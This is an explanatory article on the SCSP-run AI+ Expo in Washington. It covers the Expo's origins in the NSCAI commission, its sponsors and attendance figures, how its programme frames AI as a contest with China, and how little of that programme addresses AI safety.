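# SCSP's AI+ Expo: how it presents AI as a US–China contest, and what its critics say

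## Where the AI+ Expo came from

The AI+ Expo is an annual technology fair and conference in Washington, D.C. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded and funds, has run it since 2024. Admission is free. Technology companies, defence contractors, universities and government agencies show their work on the exhibition floor, and several hundred people, many of them officials and executives, speak on stages around it. SCSP, which sees China as the main competitor, describes the Expo as a forum for exhibiting new technology in AI and fields such as biotechnology, energy and microelectronics, and for discussing what that technology means for "U.S. and allied competitiveness".

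That aim predates both the Expo and SCSP. It goes back to a federal commission that Schmidt chaired from 2018 to 2021.

### The commission and its report

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report describes its job as advising the President and Congress on developing AI to meet the country's "national security and defense needs". The act told the commissioners to study competitiveness and technological advantage, as well as ethics, the risks of military use and international cooperation. Congress therefore made security the commission's subject, and the commissioners chose how much weight to give everything else.

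Congress and the executive branch nominated NSCAI's 15 members. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other members were technology executives, academics and national security professionals, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. They approved *The Final Report* on 1 March 2021. The report has more than 750 pages, and its 16 chapters are divided into two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition".

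In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Their complaint was about the government. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* argued that Washington was neither organised nor spending to win against a committed rival, and that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade if trends held. Schmidt said in March 2021 that "we are ahead but that they are catching up" (Defense One, 2021).

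Inside Defense, a trade news service, observed that the commissioners covered a broad range of topics but approached most of them through competition with China. This approach can be called security-first framing, which presents AI mainly as a matter of national power and puts staying ahead of a rival before other aims. Schmidt and Work did want countries to race together on goals such as discovering vaccines. They also described the contest with China as one of values as well as strength, pointing to Beijing's use of AI for surveillance and repression. But they wrote that the United States "must win" the strategic competition.

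NSCAI's plan for winning called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this as having personnel with basic digital literacy, plus the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon was to set performance goals and define a joint network architecture by the end of 2021, and its leaders were to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to give up weapons ill-suited to AI-enabled warfare, though much of the plan concerned networks, training and purchasing rules.

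The commissioners wanted non-defence federal spending on AI research to double every year, from about $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work called their $40 billion request for research a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They asked for perhaps $35 billion more to revive domestic chip manufacturing, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. To stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, the commissioners proposed combining the subsidies with export controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies.

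Schmidt and Work named the shortage of skilled staff as the greatest single obstacle to the government's use of AI. The commissioners proposed a Digital Service Academy to train civil servants, a civilian reserve of technologists, and immigration reform to attract and keep foreign researchers. They also proposed a White House council on technology competitiveness, led by the Vice President, to oversee all of this.

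#### Weapons and safety

The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that a well-tested weapon authorised by a human commander can comply with the laws of war. It says existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American weapons meet this standard, but that there is little evidence rivals have equally rigorous procedures. It also says nobody yet has the technical means to verify that a country is keeping to limits on AI-enabled weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reports the opposing view of many human rights and arms control advocates, that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war.

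The point about verification seems the strongest of these, since it holds whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's procedures. It may also be temporary, and the commissioners themselves asked for research into ways of verifying future agreements. Yet they also wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China for the same pledge, while conceding that no one could check it. They reasoned that each side has less cause to build a risky automated launch system if it believes the others are not building one. They were probably less strict about verification here because the nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, whereas a weapons ban would have made the United States give something up. The commissioners also recommended talks with both countries on how AI could destabilise a crisis.

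AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, failure or systems acting against their operators' intentions. The commissioners dealt mostly with failure. In NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, they described current systems as brittle near the limits of their competence, open to attack and hard to test with the methods that agencies used for older software. They recommended:

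- more federal research on robustness, security and interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its outputs);
- a new approach to testing, with standards and metrics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security and every branch of the armed services;
- audits, reviews of the highest-risk systems, and a way for people to raise concerns about irresponsible development.

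These are substantial proposals, and a government with no interest in competing might adopt most of them. But the commissioners justified safety largely as a condition for getting AI into use. If AI systems fail unpredictably, they wrote, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. They gave a similar reason in a separate chapter on privacy and civil liberties, where they called for redress for people harmed by government AI. They thought public trust would depend on these protections.

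The commissioners paid much less attention to more general AI, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) described breakthroughs toward it as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The final version included a call for research on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human ones. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* listed more general AI among the frontiers of research and acknowledged that few people five years earlier would have predicted the latest progress in language. Still, a reader in 2021 would have concluded that the risks of AI came mainly from hostile states, terrorists and unreliable equipment.

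### From commission to think tank

NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced SCSP, and much of the commission's staff moved to it. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's president. Schmidt again served as chair, and Work joined the board. SCSP belongs to the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the private foundation of Schmidt and his wife. SCSP's model was the Special Studies Project, which the Rockefeller family's philanthropy launched in the 1950s and Henry Kissinger led.

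SCSP's stated aim is an America "positioned and organized to win the techno-economic competition between now and 2030". By this it means rivalry between states over technology, industry and supply chains, a broader subject than Congress had given the commission. SCSP divided its work among six panels, on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, the economy, society and future technology platforms.

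The deadline also moved. The commission had wanted the military ready by 2025, but when the first Expo opened, The Washington Times (2024) quoted SCSP's view that "Success between 2025 and 2030 is critical". The change was sharper on general AI. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) described the trends leading toward it in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, and recalled that many of SCSP's staff had followed the subject since their early days at the commission.

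| NSCAI theme in 2021 | What SCSP did with it | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the competition with China | Kept | SCSP's mission of winning by 2030 |
| An AI-ready military by 2025 | Kept, with a later horizon | Defence and intelligence panels; focus on 2025 to 2030 |
| Chips and related technologies | Widened | Expo themes such as energy, biotechnology and manufacturing |
| General AI | Widened | The 2024 paper on how it will arrive |
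| Trustworthy systems | Kept, but less prominent at the Expo | Papers in 2023 on governing AI and on identifying its most consequential uses |
| Talks with Russia and China on military AI | Apparently dropped | No place in SCSP's mission statement or its summary of the Expo |

The last two rows need some caution, because a think tank can work on a subject without advertising it. But the emphasis in *AI+ Expo*, SCSP's own summary of the event, is fairly clear, since its list of topics starts with innovation leadership, economic competitiveness, defence modernisation and workforce development and ends with "the responsible deployment of transformative technologies".

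The commission had a legal mandate to advise Congress and supplied draft legislation with its recommendations. SCSP has no such mandate and has to persuade people, which it does partly by publishing and partly by holding events. It held Global Emerging Technology Summits in 2022 and 2023, with senior officials among the speakers. In May 2023 it also hosted the first Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security, a speaker series named after a former defence secretary. In announcing the Expo, SCSP (2024) presented it as building on these events. The series, now called The Exchange, takes place alongside the Expo each year.

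### The Expo year by year

Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence and intelligence contracts, was lead sponsor of the first Expo. Palantir returned as a sponsor in 2025, when SCSP also announced as sponsors Accenture Federal Services, the chip designer Arm, the coding-tool company Windsurf and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. Google and Exiger, which makes software for tracking supply chains, returned as sponsors in 2026. The figures below are SCSP's own.

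| Dates | Sponsors | Exhibitors | Speakers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 May 2024 | 29, led by Palantir | 156 | Over 400 | More than 10,000 |
| 2–4 June 2025 | 36, including Palantir | 156 or 176 | Over 500 | More than 15,000 |
| 7–9 May 2026 | Including Google and Exiger | Over 200 (undated figure) | Over 600 (undated figure) | Over 18,000 registered (undated figure) |
| 24–25 May 2027 (planned) | – | – | – | – |

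The totals for 2024 come from SCSP's *Palantir, Accenture Federal Services, American Security Fund, Windsurf, and Arm Partner* (2025). SCSP's figures for 2025 are inconsistent. A release of 28 April about Exiger gave 176 exhibitors for 2025 (SCSP, 2026), but a release about Google a week later gave 156 (SCSP, 2026). The 2024 total was also 156, so someone may well have copied it from an old release, and 176 looks likelier. Copying might also explain why SCSP reported attendees from exactly 84 countries in both years, though that could be a coincidence. SCSP's *2025 AI+Expo* recap page gives over 40 sponsors for 2025, while the releases give 36. The figures still show a growing event, but they are promotional and SCSP evidently did not check them closely.

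Attendance is the least certain of these figures. On the opening day in 2024, The Washington Times reported that more than 11,000 people had registered, and SCSP later claimed more than 10,000 attendees. If both figures are right, about nine in ten registrants came, which would be a very good turnout for a free event. SCSP may have counted registrations, or people may have signed up at the door. The figure of 18,000 in SCSP's *Exhibit in 2027*, a sales page for prospective exhibitors, is explicitly for registrations, so comparing it with the 15,000 "attendees" of 2025 is not a reliable measure of growth. The page's totals are also undated, and may describe the 2026 event or what SCSP expects in 2027.

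SCSP lists a small start-up booth at the 2027 expo for $2,200 and a 900-square-foot space for $50,500. Sponsorships cost extra. That year's expo will last two days instead of three, with a larger exhibition area and more room for start-ups. SCSP wrote of educating the public about AI in its releases for earlier expos. It now offers exhibitors access to more than 18,000 "key decision makers", although its list of who attends still includes students.

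## How the programme presents AI as a contest with China

In its publicity for the Expo, SCSP writes mostly about American leadership and seldom names a rival. The organisers said in Electronic Products & Technology's listing, *AI Expo for National Competitiveness* (2024), that they wanted to "solidify the United States' position as the leader in critical, emerging technologies". Speakers and exhibitors have been much more direct in identifying China as the rival. The Wire China (2025), a news magazine whose sister company sponsored the Expo that year, found competition with China "hanging over almost every discussion", as it had been in 2024.

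### The main stage

The flagship panel of the first Expo featured Schmidt; Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir; Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and David Cohen, then deputy director of the CIA. According to the journalist Jack Poulson, who quoted the panel at length in *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* (2024), Karp and Milley did most of the talking, and they talked less about China than about the war in Gaza and the American students protesting against it. Milley said people should not be self-righteous about Israel, because the United States had killed many innocent people in Mosul and Raqqa and had destroyed 69 Japanese cities, not counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Karp argued that strength prevents war and that the protesters, whom he called useful idiots of Iran and China, were giving Hamas a reason to hold out. He said that if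 the West lost the debate on campuses, it would never be able to deploy an army again.

China comes into this argument only as a country that gains from American dissent. The panellists put national power first but put little emphasis on an AI race. Poulson was plainly hostile to their view of the war and may have chosen quotations with that in mind, so the full conversation could have included more about technology.

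According to Friden and Griffin (2024), in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping modern warfare*, Karp told Fox News in an interview at the Expo that the way to prevent a war with China was to build software-driven weapons that frighten America's adversaries. He also said the United States should dominate AI first and then set rules to contain it, as he thought it had done with nuclear weapons. The history of nuclear weapons does not support him very well, because the American monopoly ended in 1949 and the treaties limiting American and Soviet arsenals came only after the Soviet Union had built a large one.

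Other speakers in 2024 described Silicon Valley and the government as already allied. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, recalled Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme for drone targeting that Google employees had protested against. He said "that debate's over" about the idea that technology companies might stay out of defence. He credited Ukraine and Israel with the change, and said that national defence, economic defence and technology "are all now one thing". Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of the consultancy WestExec Advisors, said that technology companies and intelligence agencies had also got past Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance. Policy executives from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spoke on a panel about why people should move between government and industry to keep the country competitive.

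Mulchandani was probably right about executives, but his claim seems to fit employees less well. Poulson pointed out that Google had fired more than 50 workers in the previous month for protesting against its cloud contract with Israel.

Speakers' views of China's AI industry changed within a year. In 2024 they put it up to three years behind America's, and Karp said that "there is no tech scene in China." By June 2025, The Wire China reported, participants were acknowledging China's strength in open-source AI, chips, drones and robotics. In his keynote that month, Schmidt imagined a rival only about six months behind. But the advice barely changed. Whether they thought the American lead was comfortable or nearly gone, speakers wanted the United States to invest and move faster. That advice can be consistent with either view, because a lead may be worth protecting at any size, but it means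 the case for racing depended less on the size of the gap than one might expect.

Speakers also cited "outrunning China" as a reason for policies that people wanted on other grounds. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, used it to defend tax credits for nuclear and geothermal power, some of which Republicans in Congress were considering repealing. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, used it against copyright holders who were suing AI companies over training data. Speakers said less about policies that could weaken American research, although the White House had just proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Egemen Koleman, a Princeton professor who works on AI for fusion, told one panel that he had lost his funding even though the White House claimed its budget request spared AI, fusion and quantum research.

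In his 2025 keynote, Schmidt imagined rebuilding the American military from nothing. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes his design. One layer of drones would fly high and watch everything through cameras, sharing what they saw over an AI network that an enemy could not easily jam. When they found a target, they would immediately send in a second layer of bomber drones. Schmidt thought this would make it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land", and he also wanted defensive swarms to protect American assets. He asked for a small amount of government money for companies wanting to build such systems, many of which were exhibiting at the Expo.

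This design looks like a lesson from Ukraine. It fits a war over Taiwan less well, since that would involve long distances and a lot of fighting at sea. In the passage Goldman quotes, Schmidt did not explain where a human commander would approve a strike. The commission he chaired had relied on that approval when it defended autonomous weapons as lawful.

### Buyers and sellers

At The Exchange in June 2025, military leaders spoke to companies as buyers. "Please, become rich off selling to the United States Army," Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told them. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* places the remark in the context of an executive order that April directing the Pentagon to prioritise commercially available products. Driscoll apologised for the Army's record as a customer and promised companies clearer signals about what it would buy.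 He and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, described buying Meta's Ray-Ban glasses off the shelf and letting their engineers experiment with them. George asked companies to help him make the case for more flexible funding, so that the Army would not have to keep buying the same thing.

George drew his example of fast-changing warfare from Ukraine. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Service Leaders Talk Emerging Technologies at AI Expo* (2025), he noted that the systems Ukraine used to attack Russian air bases were cheap compared with what they destroyed. The generals were therefore thinking about more than one war, and much of their case for buying faster would hold even without China.

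Rhombus Power, the lead sponsor in 2025, sells forecasts to governments. Its Guardian product uses a large language model to help the Pentagon plan budgets, and its Ambient product predicts events for defence officials. The company became known in 2022 for forecasting Russia's invasion of Ukraine to within a day, with 80 per cent certainty, from troop movements and soldiers' spending. Its chief executive, Anshuman Roy, has claimed that about 25,000 of roughly 32,000 predictions that Ambient made in 2023 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, because a forecaster who says every day that no war will start tomorrow is nearly always right.

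Rhombus works only with the United States and its allies, and has branches in Japan, Taiwan, India, the Philippines and South Korea. "I think we have them surrounded," Roy told SCSP in a podcast before the Expo. The New Republic found no mention of a war with China at the company's booth, where visitors watched case studies through virtual reality headsets. But on stage, Poulson reported in *Google-affiliated military AI expo cracks down on journalists amid Code Pink disruptions*, Rhombus promoted Ambient in a conversation with Gilberto Teodoro, the Philippine defence secretary, and advertised its work on information operations against China.

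All of these companies have a commercial reason to stress the threat from China, whether or not they are right about it. How often exhibitors mention China is therefore much stronger evidence about what the Pentagon is buying than about China.

### The exhibition floor

Palantir's demonstrations presented the contest most literally. The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024) opens with one from that year's expo. Under a sign reading "To Empower Warfighters", a former submarine officer used Palantir's mapping platform, Gaia, to show an alarming scenario in the waters around Kinmen, an island that Taiwan governs a few miles from the Chinese coast. The article's headline uses the name of China's policy of joining civilian technology to military needs. In another 2024 demonstration, Palantir's software used a tip from South Korean intelligence to find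 a suspicious cargo ship hiding in busy Pacific sea lanes. In 2025 the company showed a model from Anthropic answering questions about where ships were in the South China Sea.

Demonstrations like these can be more persuasive than speeches, because a speaker who calls China an adversary has to give reasons, and listeners may disagree. Visitors to the Palantir booth see a confrontation already under way and learn how to handle it faster.

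In the expo's drone arena in 2025, members of the armed services wearing virtual reality headsets raced drones around an obstacle course set up by the U.S. National Drone Association. The association wants the military to "compete and win" in drone warfare, and hopes to build up to a national drone "Superbowl". Schmidt urged his audience to watch young competitors beating adults. In *The Countdown is On* (2026), Bajraktari advertised races between service members and AI-piloted drones at that year's expo. SCSP's *Insights at the AI+ Expo* also mentions a drone assembly workshop and flight simulators for visitors.

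The racing drones of 2025 showed how far American manufacturers depend on China. Each cost $1,500. Cheyanne Dwyer of Building Momentum, which made them, told The Wire China that this was three times the price of a drone with Chinese parts, and that using only American parts would roughly quadruple it. That implies about $500 for the Chinese version and $6,000 for the American one. Robot makers faced a similar gap. Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, costs up to $250,000, while a police department in Washington state had bought a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree for around $3,000. The Unitree model is much lighter, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. A representative of the Swiss firm Anybotics said its customers would not consider Chinese products anyway, because of concerns about quality, safety and politics.

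These prices are a better reason to worry about China than those given in most of the speeches. They also suggest that manufacturing hardware cheaply is a problem, and faster AI development would not obviously solve it.

The careers stage had a broader purpose. Its 2026 speakers included Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, and representatives of OpenAI, IBM, the State Department's training centre and ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. A student seeking advice about working in AI could come away considering a job in national security. Still, AMT (2025), a manufacturing trade association, found that the event as a whole leaned heavily towards government and defence, especially drones.

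### Sessions about China

Specialists on China have given a more complicated account than the keynote speakers. Datenna's *Insights from the AI + EXPO* (2025) summarises a 2025 panel at which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said Beijing could set a strategy for 10 or 20 years without elections interrupting it. She also said it encourages Chinese organisations to share and sell data, while the West concentrates on preventing theft. But the panel also discussed China's shrinking population, heavy debt and the disappearance of foreign venture capital, which had left the government funding thousands of risky companies.

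Jaap van Etten, the chief executive of Datenna, told the audience that the West needed a "whole-of-nation" effort to monitor Chinese innovation. Datenna sells such monitoring, so this was partly a sales pitch. He preferred, however, to block particular collaborations that could help the Chinese military rather than impose broad restrictions on people. Daniel Rosen of Rhodium Group, another panellist, told The Wire China that the United States needed to know how to involve foreign researchers, including Chinese ones, if it wanted scale.

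On 6 May 2026, the day before the exhibition floor opened, SCSP held a full day of discussions called "The China Challenge: The View from Taiwan". SCSP's *Invitation* (2026) listed discussions of the economic basis of competition with China, supply chains for chips, drones and batteries, and the use of AI to spread and detect propaganda. The subject continued over the following days, including at the Expo's bookstore, where the historian Eyck Freymann discussed his book on defending Taiwan. According to SCSP's *Defending Taiwan, PRC Doublethink & Information Manipulation, and Taiwanese Tea* (2026), he argued that the United States had prepared well for conventional war but remained vulnerable to economic coercion and to hostile acts short of war.

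The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, held a panel the next day called "From Funding to Foundries: How China Builds AI Power". IST's *From Funding to Foundries* (2026) names the panellists as Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, Samm Sacks of Yale, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation and Jost Wübbeke of the consultancy Sinolytics. They discussed four premises, which IST's *How China Builds AI Power* (2026) sets out:

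- China does not plan its AI industry centrally. Beijing sets a direction and supplies money, and then companies, local governments and laboratories compete.
- China's strength lies less in making the most advanced models than in spreading AI through the rest of the economy.
- American export controls are changing Chinese AI development without stopping it.
- Building every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, matters more to China in the long run than dominating any one of them.

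The first premise corrects a picture that many speakers at the Expo had relied on, including some on the 2025 panel. Local governments in China waste a lot of money by duplicating one another's projects, and the IST panellists said Beijing often accepts this waste as a consequence of constant experimentation. Observers therefore have little reason to conclude from waste that China's system is failing, or from an impressive company that it follows a master plan.

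The second point weakens the idea of a race more, because a race needs a finish line. If the advantage goes to the country that makes the most use of AI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces, the United States could have the best model at a given moment and still fall behind. The panellists cited robotics as a field where China's manufacturing base might give it this advantage.

They said export controls had limited China's access to advanced chips and helped preserve an American lead in the strongest models, but had also pushed Chinese companies to invest in domestic chips and more efficient software. IST added that Chinese firms had released several models competitive with the leading ones in the weeks before President Trump's visit to Beijing that month. The controls evidently did not secure a wide lead on their own, though they may still have been worthwhile, since China might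 have done better without them.

The panellists also argued that rivals can cooperate. They wanted sustained coordination on shared catastrophic risks, including loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. IST's summary does not attribute most of these points to individuals, so it is hard to tell how much the four agreed. IST still took a durable American advantage as the goal, and concluded that it depends on finance, hardware, talent and wide use of AI at home.

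### The change of emphasis by 2026

The stage programme in May 2026 covered much more than defence. The examples below come from the agenda highlights that SCSP published.

| Theme | Examples from the 2026 agenda |
|---|---|
| Industry | "Turbocharging America's Industrial Comeback"; "AI, Industry, and the American Dream" |
| Finance | "Financing the Next American Century"; a keynote by Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission |
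| Jobs | An interview on how AI is changing careers; a talk on "Breaking into Tech in 2026" |
| American renewal | "The Case for American Optimism"; "Technology and the Golden Age of America" |

The simplest explanation for the patriotic titles is that 2026 was the United States' 250th anniversary. Bajraktari invited visitors to a reception celebrating 250 years of American innovation, and The Exchange's theme was "America at 300: Force of the Future".

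SCSP kept using the language of a race. In *Technology's Defining Moment Is Now*, it told prospective visitors "The Race Is On. And America Is Built to Finish First", without naming a rival. In a release about Google's sponsorship, SCSP quoted Bajraktari on a "global race for tech leadership". He wrote elsewhere that the Expo's technologies and alliances would determine whether American values defined the next century. Given SCSP's mission, readers would almost certainly have understood that the rival he had in mind was China.

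The importance of the contest with China varies by session, though. An Exiger session on "Supply Chains, AI and the Fight for Economic Dominance" makes little sense without a rival, and much of the worry about American manufacturing comes from dependence on Chinese parts. Advice on getting a first job in technology would be useful even if China had no AI industry, as would much of the material on financial regulation. China probably remained the main reason for the industrial sessions and became more of a background assumption elsewhere. In its pitch for 2027, SCSP continues in this direction by listing financial technology and cryptocurrency alongside defence among attendees' interests.

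The change may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the evidence for 2024 and 2025 comes from reporters who were looking for talk about China and war, while much of the evidence for 2026 comes from SCSP's agenda and publicity. Speakers in 2026 may have said plenty about China in sessions whose titles did not mention it. SCSP had also written about American leadership from the start.

Some of the programme did not fit the theme of a contest with China. The "Innovation Under Fire" day in 2026 was about Ukraine's war with Russia. Colossal Biosciences gave a talk on reviving extinct species, and families could build robots on the Saturday. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, has attended every year. Tang said little about China in an interview on the Expo's live stage, which archive.tw (2026) transcribed. Tang singled out a conversation from the Taiwan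 day about the civic institutions that people need to build around AI. Tang favoured small systems that communities can adjust for themselves over one huge model, and described how Taiwan had used AI to find agreement among groups of about ten people on a law against deepfake scams. Tang said such scams fell by more than 94 per cent in 2025.

The Africa AI Village, which the technology company Qhala hosted on 7 May, also focused on small, practical systems. Its organisers wanted to discuss what they called the "Missing 90%" of AI, meaning efficient local tools for real problems, and the infrastructure and skills that African countries need to use them. In its invitation, SCSP did not argue that the Village was part of the contest with China, though one could make that case, since the IST panellists said that China is trying to shape how other countries adopt AI and which standards they follow.

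## How much AI safety is discussed at the Expo

Speakers and exhibitors at the Expo have dealt fairly often with responsible use of AI and with hostile uses of it. They have said less about protecting civilians, and very little about AI systems that people can no longer control. How much safety one finds there depends on what one counts, because the word can cover at least four concerns:

- reliable and lawful use, meaning that a system works as intended and its users stay within the law;
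- harm to civilians in war, when armed forces use AI to find and attack targets;
- misuse by adversaries, such as hostile states, criminals or terrorists;
- loss of control of advanced systems.

Progress on one of these need not help with the others. A drone that reliably obeys its operator can still kill civilians.

### Session titles in 2026

SCSP's page of agenda highlights for 2026 has 71 entries, including a Boston Dynamics demonstration listed twice. The table lists each entry under one theme, based on its title or, where SCSP gave only a speaker's name, on the speaker's job or the stage.

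| Theme | Entries |
|---|---|
| Careers and education | 18 |
| Robots, science and product demonstrations | 10 |
| Industry, energy and finance | 8 |
| China or war | 6 |
| AI safety | 0 |
| Other, including American renewal and partner countries | 9 |
| Only the name of an organisation | 20 |

No title contains "safety" or "alignment". The closest are two Saturday workshops, IBM's on teaching "Responsible AI" and MIT's "Human-in-the-Loop" workshop on building with AI. Both are under education in the table, and moving them to safety would raise the safety count to two. Some of the other classifications are debatable too. For instance, Exiger's session on supply chains is under war because its title calls them "a new domain of warfare", but it could easily go under industry.

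The count is better evidence of what SCSP chose to advertise than of what people discussed. The highlights cover only a small part of an event with hundreds of speakers and, according to SCSP's pitch for 2027, more than 50 workshops and events. They omit a panel on "AI In Operational Decisionmaking" that Bajraktari mentioned in his preview, and its speakers may well have discussed when to trust a system. The count is also incomplete because 20 entries don't state a subject. One gives only IST's name, and that event turned out to be the panel on China's AI industry. Another names only EqualAI, an AI governance group whose event was probably about responsible use.

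Fuller agendas would show more clearly how much safety is discussed, but SCSP's recap page, *2026 AI+Expo*, advertises "comprehensive" agendas for all three years without listing any sessions. Like the highlights, two partial programmes include little about safety. SCSP's *The Xchange* lists 14 sessions for one day of The Exchange in 2026, and the closest to safety is "Why Machines Fail at Teaming", by a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2025 Demo Schedule* (2025) lists 17 demonstrations and 18 talks, almost all about science. One demonstration was about red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses.

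A session can also cover risk without mentioning it in the title. Schmidt spent part of his May 2026 session at The Exchange, "The Future of Technology at 300", on cyberattacks, terrorism and the difficulty of getting countries to agree on limits.

### Reliable and lawful use

At the first Expo, in May 2024, Elham Tabassi gave a keynote interview about managing the risks of AI. She was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which NSCAI had wanted to set metrics for testing AI. Washington AI Network's *NIST’s Chief AI Advisor Elham Tabassi Discusses the U.S. Government’s AI Efforts* summarises her case for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. She said that people wrongly see safety as opposed to innovation, and that NIST consults psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers. She wanted technology that makes it easy to do the right thing, hard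 to do the wrong thing, and easy to recover from a mistake.

The interviewer also asked whether China might exploit NIST's public evaluations of AI systems. Tabassi defended open science, arguing that it is better to know what other countries' systems can do than to guess. She added that foreign participants go through extra vetting. Her answer was unusual for the Expo because she treated contact with a rival as a source of information as well as a risk.

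On the same day, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held a roundtable on trust and safety in consumer products, with a dozen participants from companies, investors, universities and civil society groups. *IST Hosts Trust & Safety Roundtable at AI Expo* (2024) reports a standing-room-only audience. The participants discussed misinformation, fraud using deepfakes, pornography made without the subject's consent, and biased decisions about credit, insurance and healthcare. They put a lot of hope in voluntary industry standards and in the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST was then setting up.

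Govind Shivkumar of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wanted $100 million from the federal government and $100 million from companies for a unit to develop new safety tools. Belle Torek of the Human Rights Campaign pointed out that companies were laying off the staff who do this work. Var Shankar of the Responsible AI Institute worried that people assess one company or one use at a time, and that nobody was studying how the many uses of AI would interact. He also asked whether the field was working on the right problems, given the potential risks, which was probably the closest anyone at the roundtable came to asking about more advanced systems.

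Responsible use still featured in 2026, though the evidence is weaker. George Washington University (2026) planned a booth through its Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Institute, but it invited projects on AI, robotics, biotechnology or advanced manufacturing, so the institute's name is little evidence of what visitors saw.

Jobs were a more common worry that year. WTOP's *Inside DC’s AI expo, industry leaders discuss same fears held by many* describes them as a frequent topic on the stages and in the conference rooms. Miriam Vogel, the chief executive of EqualAI, said leaders needed to take the problem seriously. According to Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, a machine transcript of Schmidt's session, he agreed that AI was making it harder for young programmers to find work and was replacing some customer service staff, but he expected economic growth to leave employers short of workers. Unemployment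 does not fit any of the four meanings of safety, but these discussions show that speakers were willing to talk about AI's downsides, at least familiar ones.

### Harm to civilians in war

The 2024 programme included a panel on human rights and a session by Palantir on civilian harm. Palantir's session is relevant to safety, but the company sells military software and has an obvious interest in showing that its customers can use it with care. Goldman reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross's booth at the 2025 Expo displayed graffiti-style questions such as "Does AI make wars better or worse?"

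Some visitors had similar doubts. Luke Miller, a student in a wargames club, told Goldman that AI in national security was "supposed to be a sobering moment", and that Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases a few days earlier was concerning. The generals at The Exchange had cited the same attack as a reason to buy cheaper weapons faster.

In 2026, Schmidt, who had just returned from Ukraine, talked about the human cost of war. He described soldiers spending at least 50 days in foxholes while some drones brought them food and water and others killed anyone who looked out. He called the war horrible several times, but concluded that the United States should spend less on tanks and artillery and more on automated weapons.

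Schmidt also addressed the role of humans, which his 2025 proposal for a drone army had left open. In CEO Interviews' *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), another transcript of the session, he says that future combat will be mostly robotic but subject to the laws of war, and that he strongly supports the American policy of human oversight, which he helped write. This is a real commitment, but he did not say how oversight would work when a swarm attacks from every direction at once, as he expected. A person could approve the whole attack in advance or each strike separately, and approving each strike would protect civilians much better.

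### Misuse by adversaries

Misuse of AI fits easily into an event about national competition, because the people misusing it are often the country's rivals. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held a side event on influence operations. IST's *Securing Our Autonomy* (2025) lists panellists from OpenAI, RAND, the Council on Foreign Relations and the National Defense University, who discussed how hostile groups could use AI to target particular people with psychological operations, and how society could resist. The Taiwan day in 2026 also covered AI propaganda.

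IST's events covered consumer protection in 2024, hostile influence in 2025 and China's AI industry in 2026. Its subjects moved closer to the Expo's main theme each year, but three events by one think tank are not enough to establish a trend, and IST may have covered consumer safety elsewhere.

Schmidt gave the most detailed warning about misuse in May 2026. He cited Anthropic's Mythos as the first of a set of models powerful enough to carry out cyberattacks, and guessed that there would soon be about ten, mostly American or Chinese. He was more worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He asked how anyone would find out if someone added dangerous abilities to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. With the largest American models, he said, the police or the military at least know which company to call. He thought open release could eventually enable a new kind of lone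 terrorist, and that preventing this would require many parties to agree.

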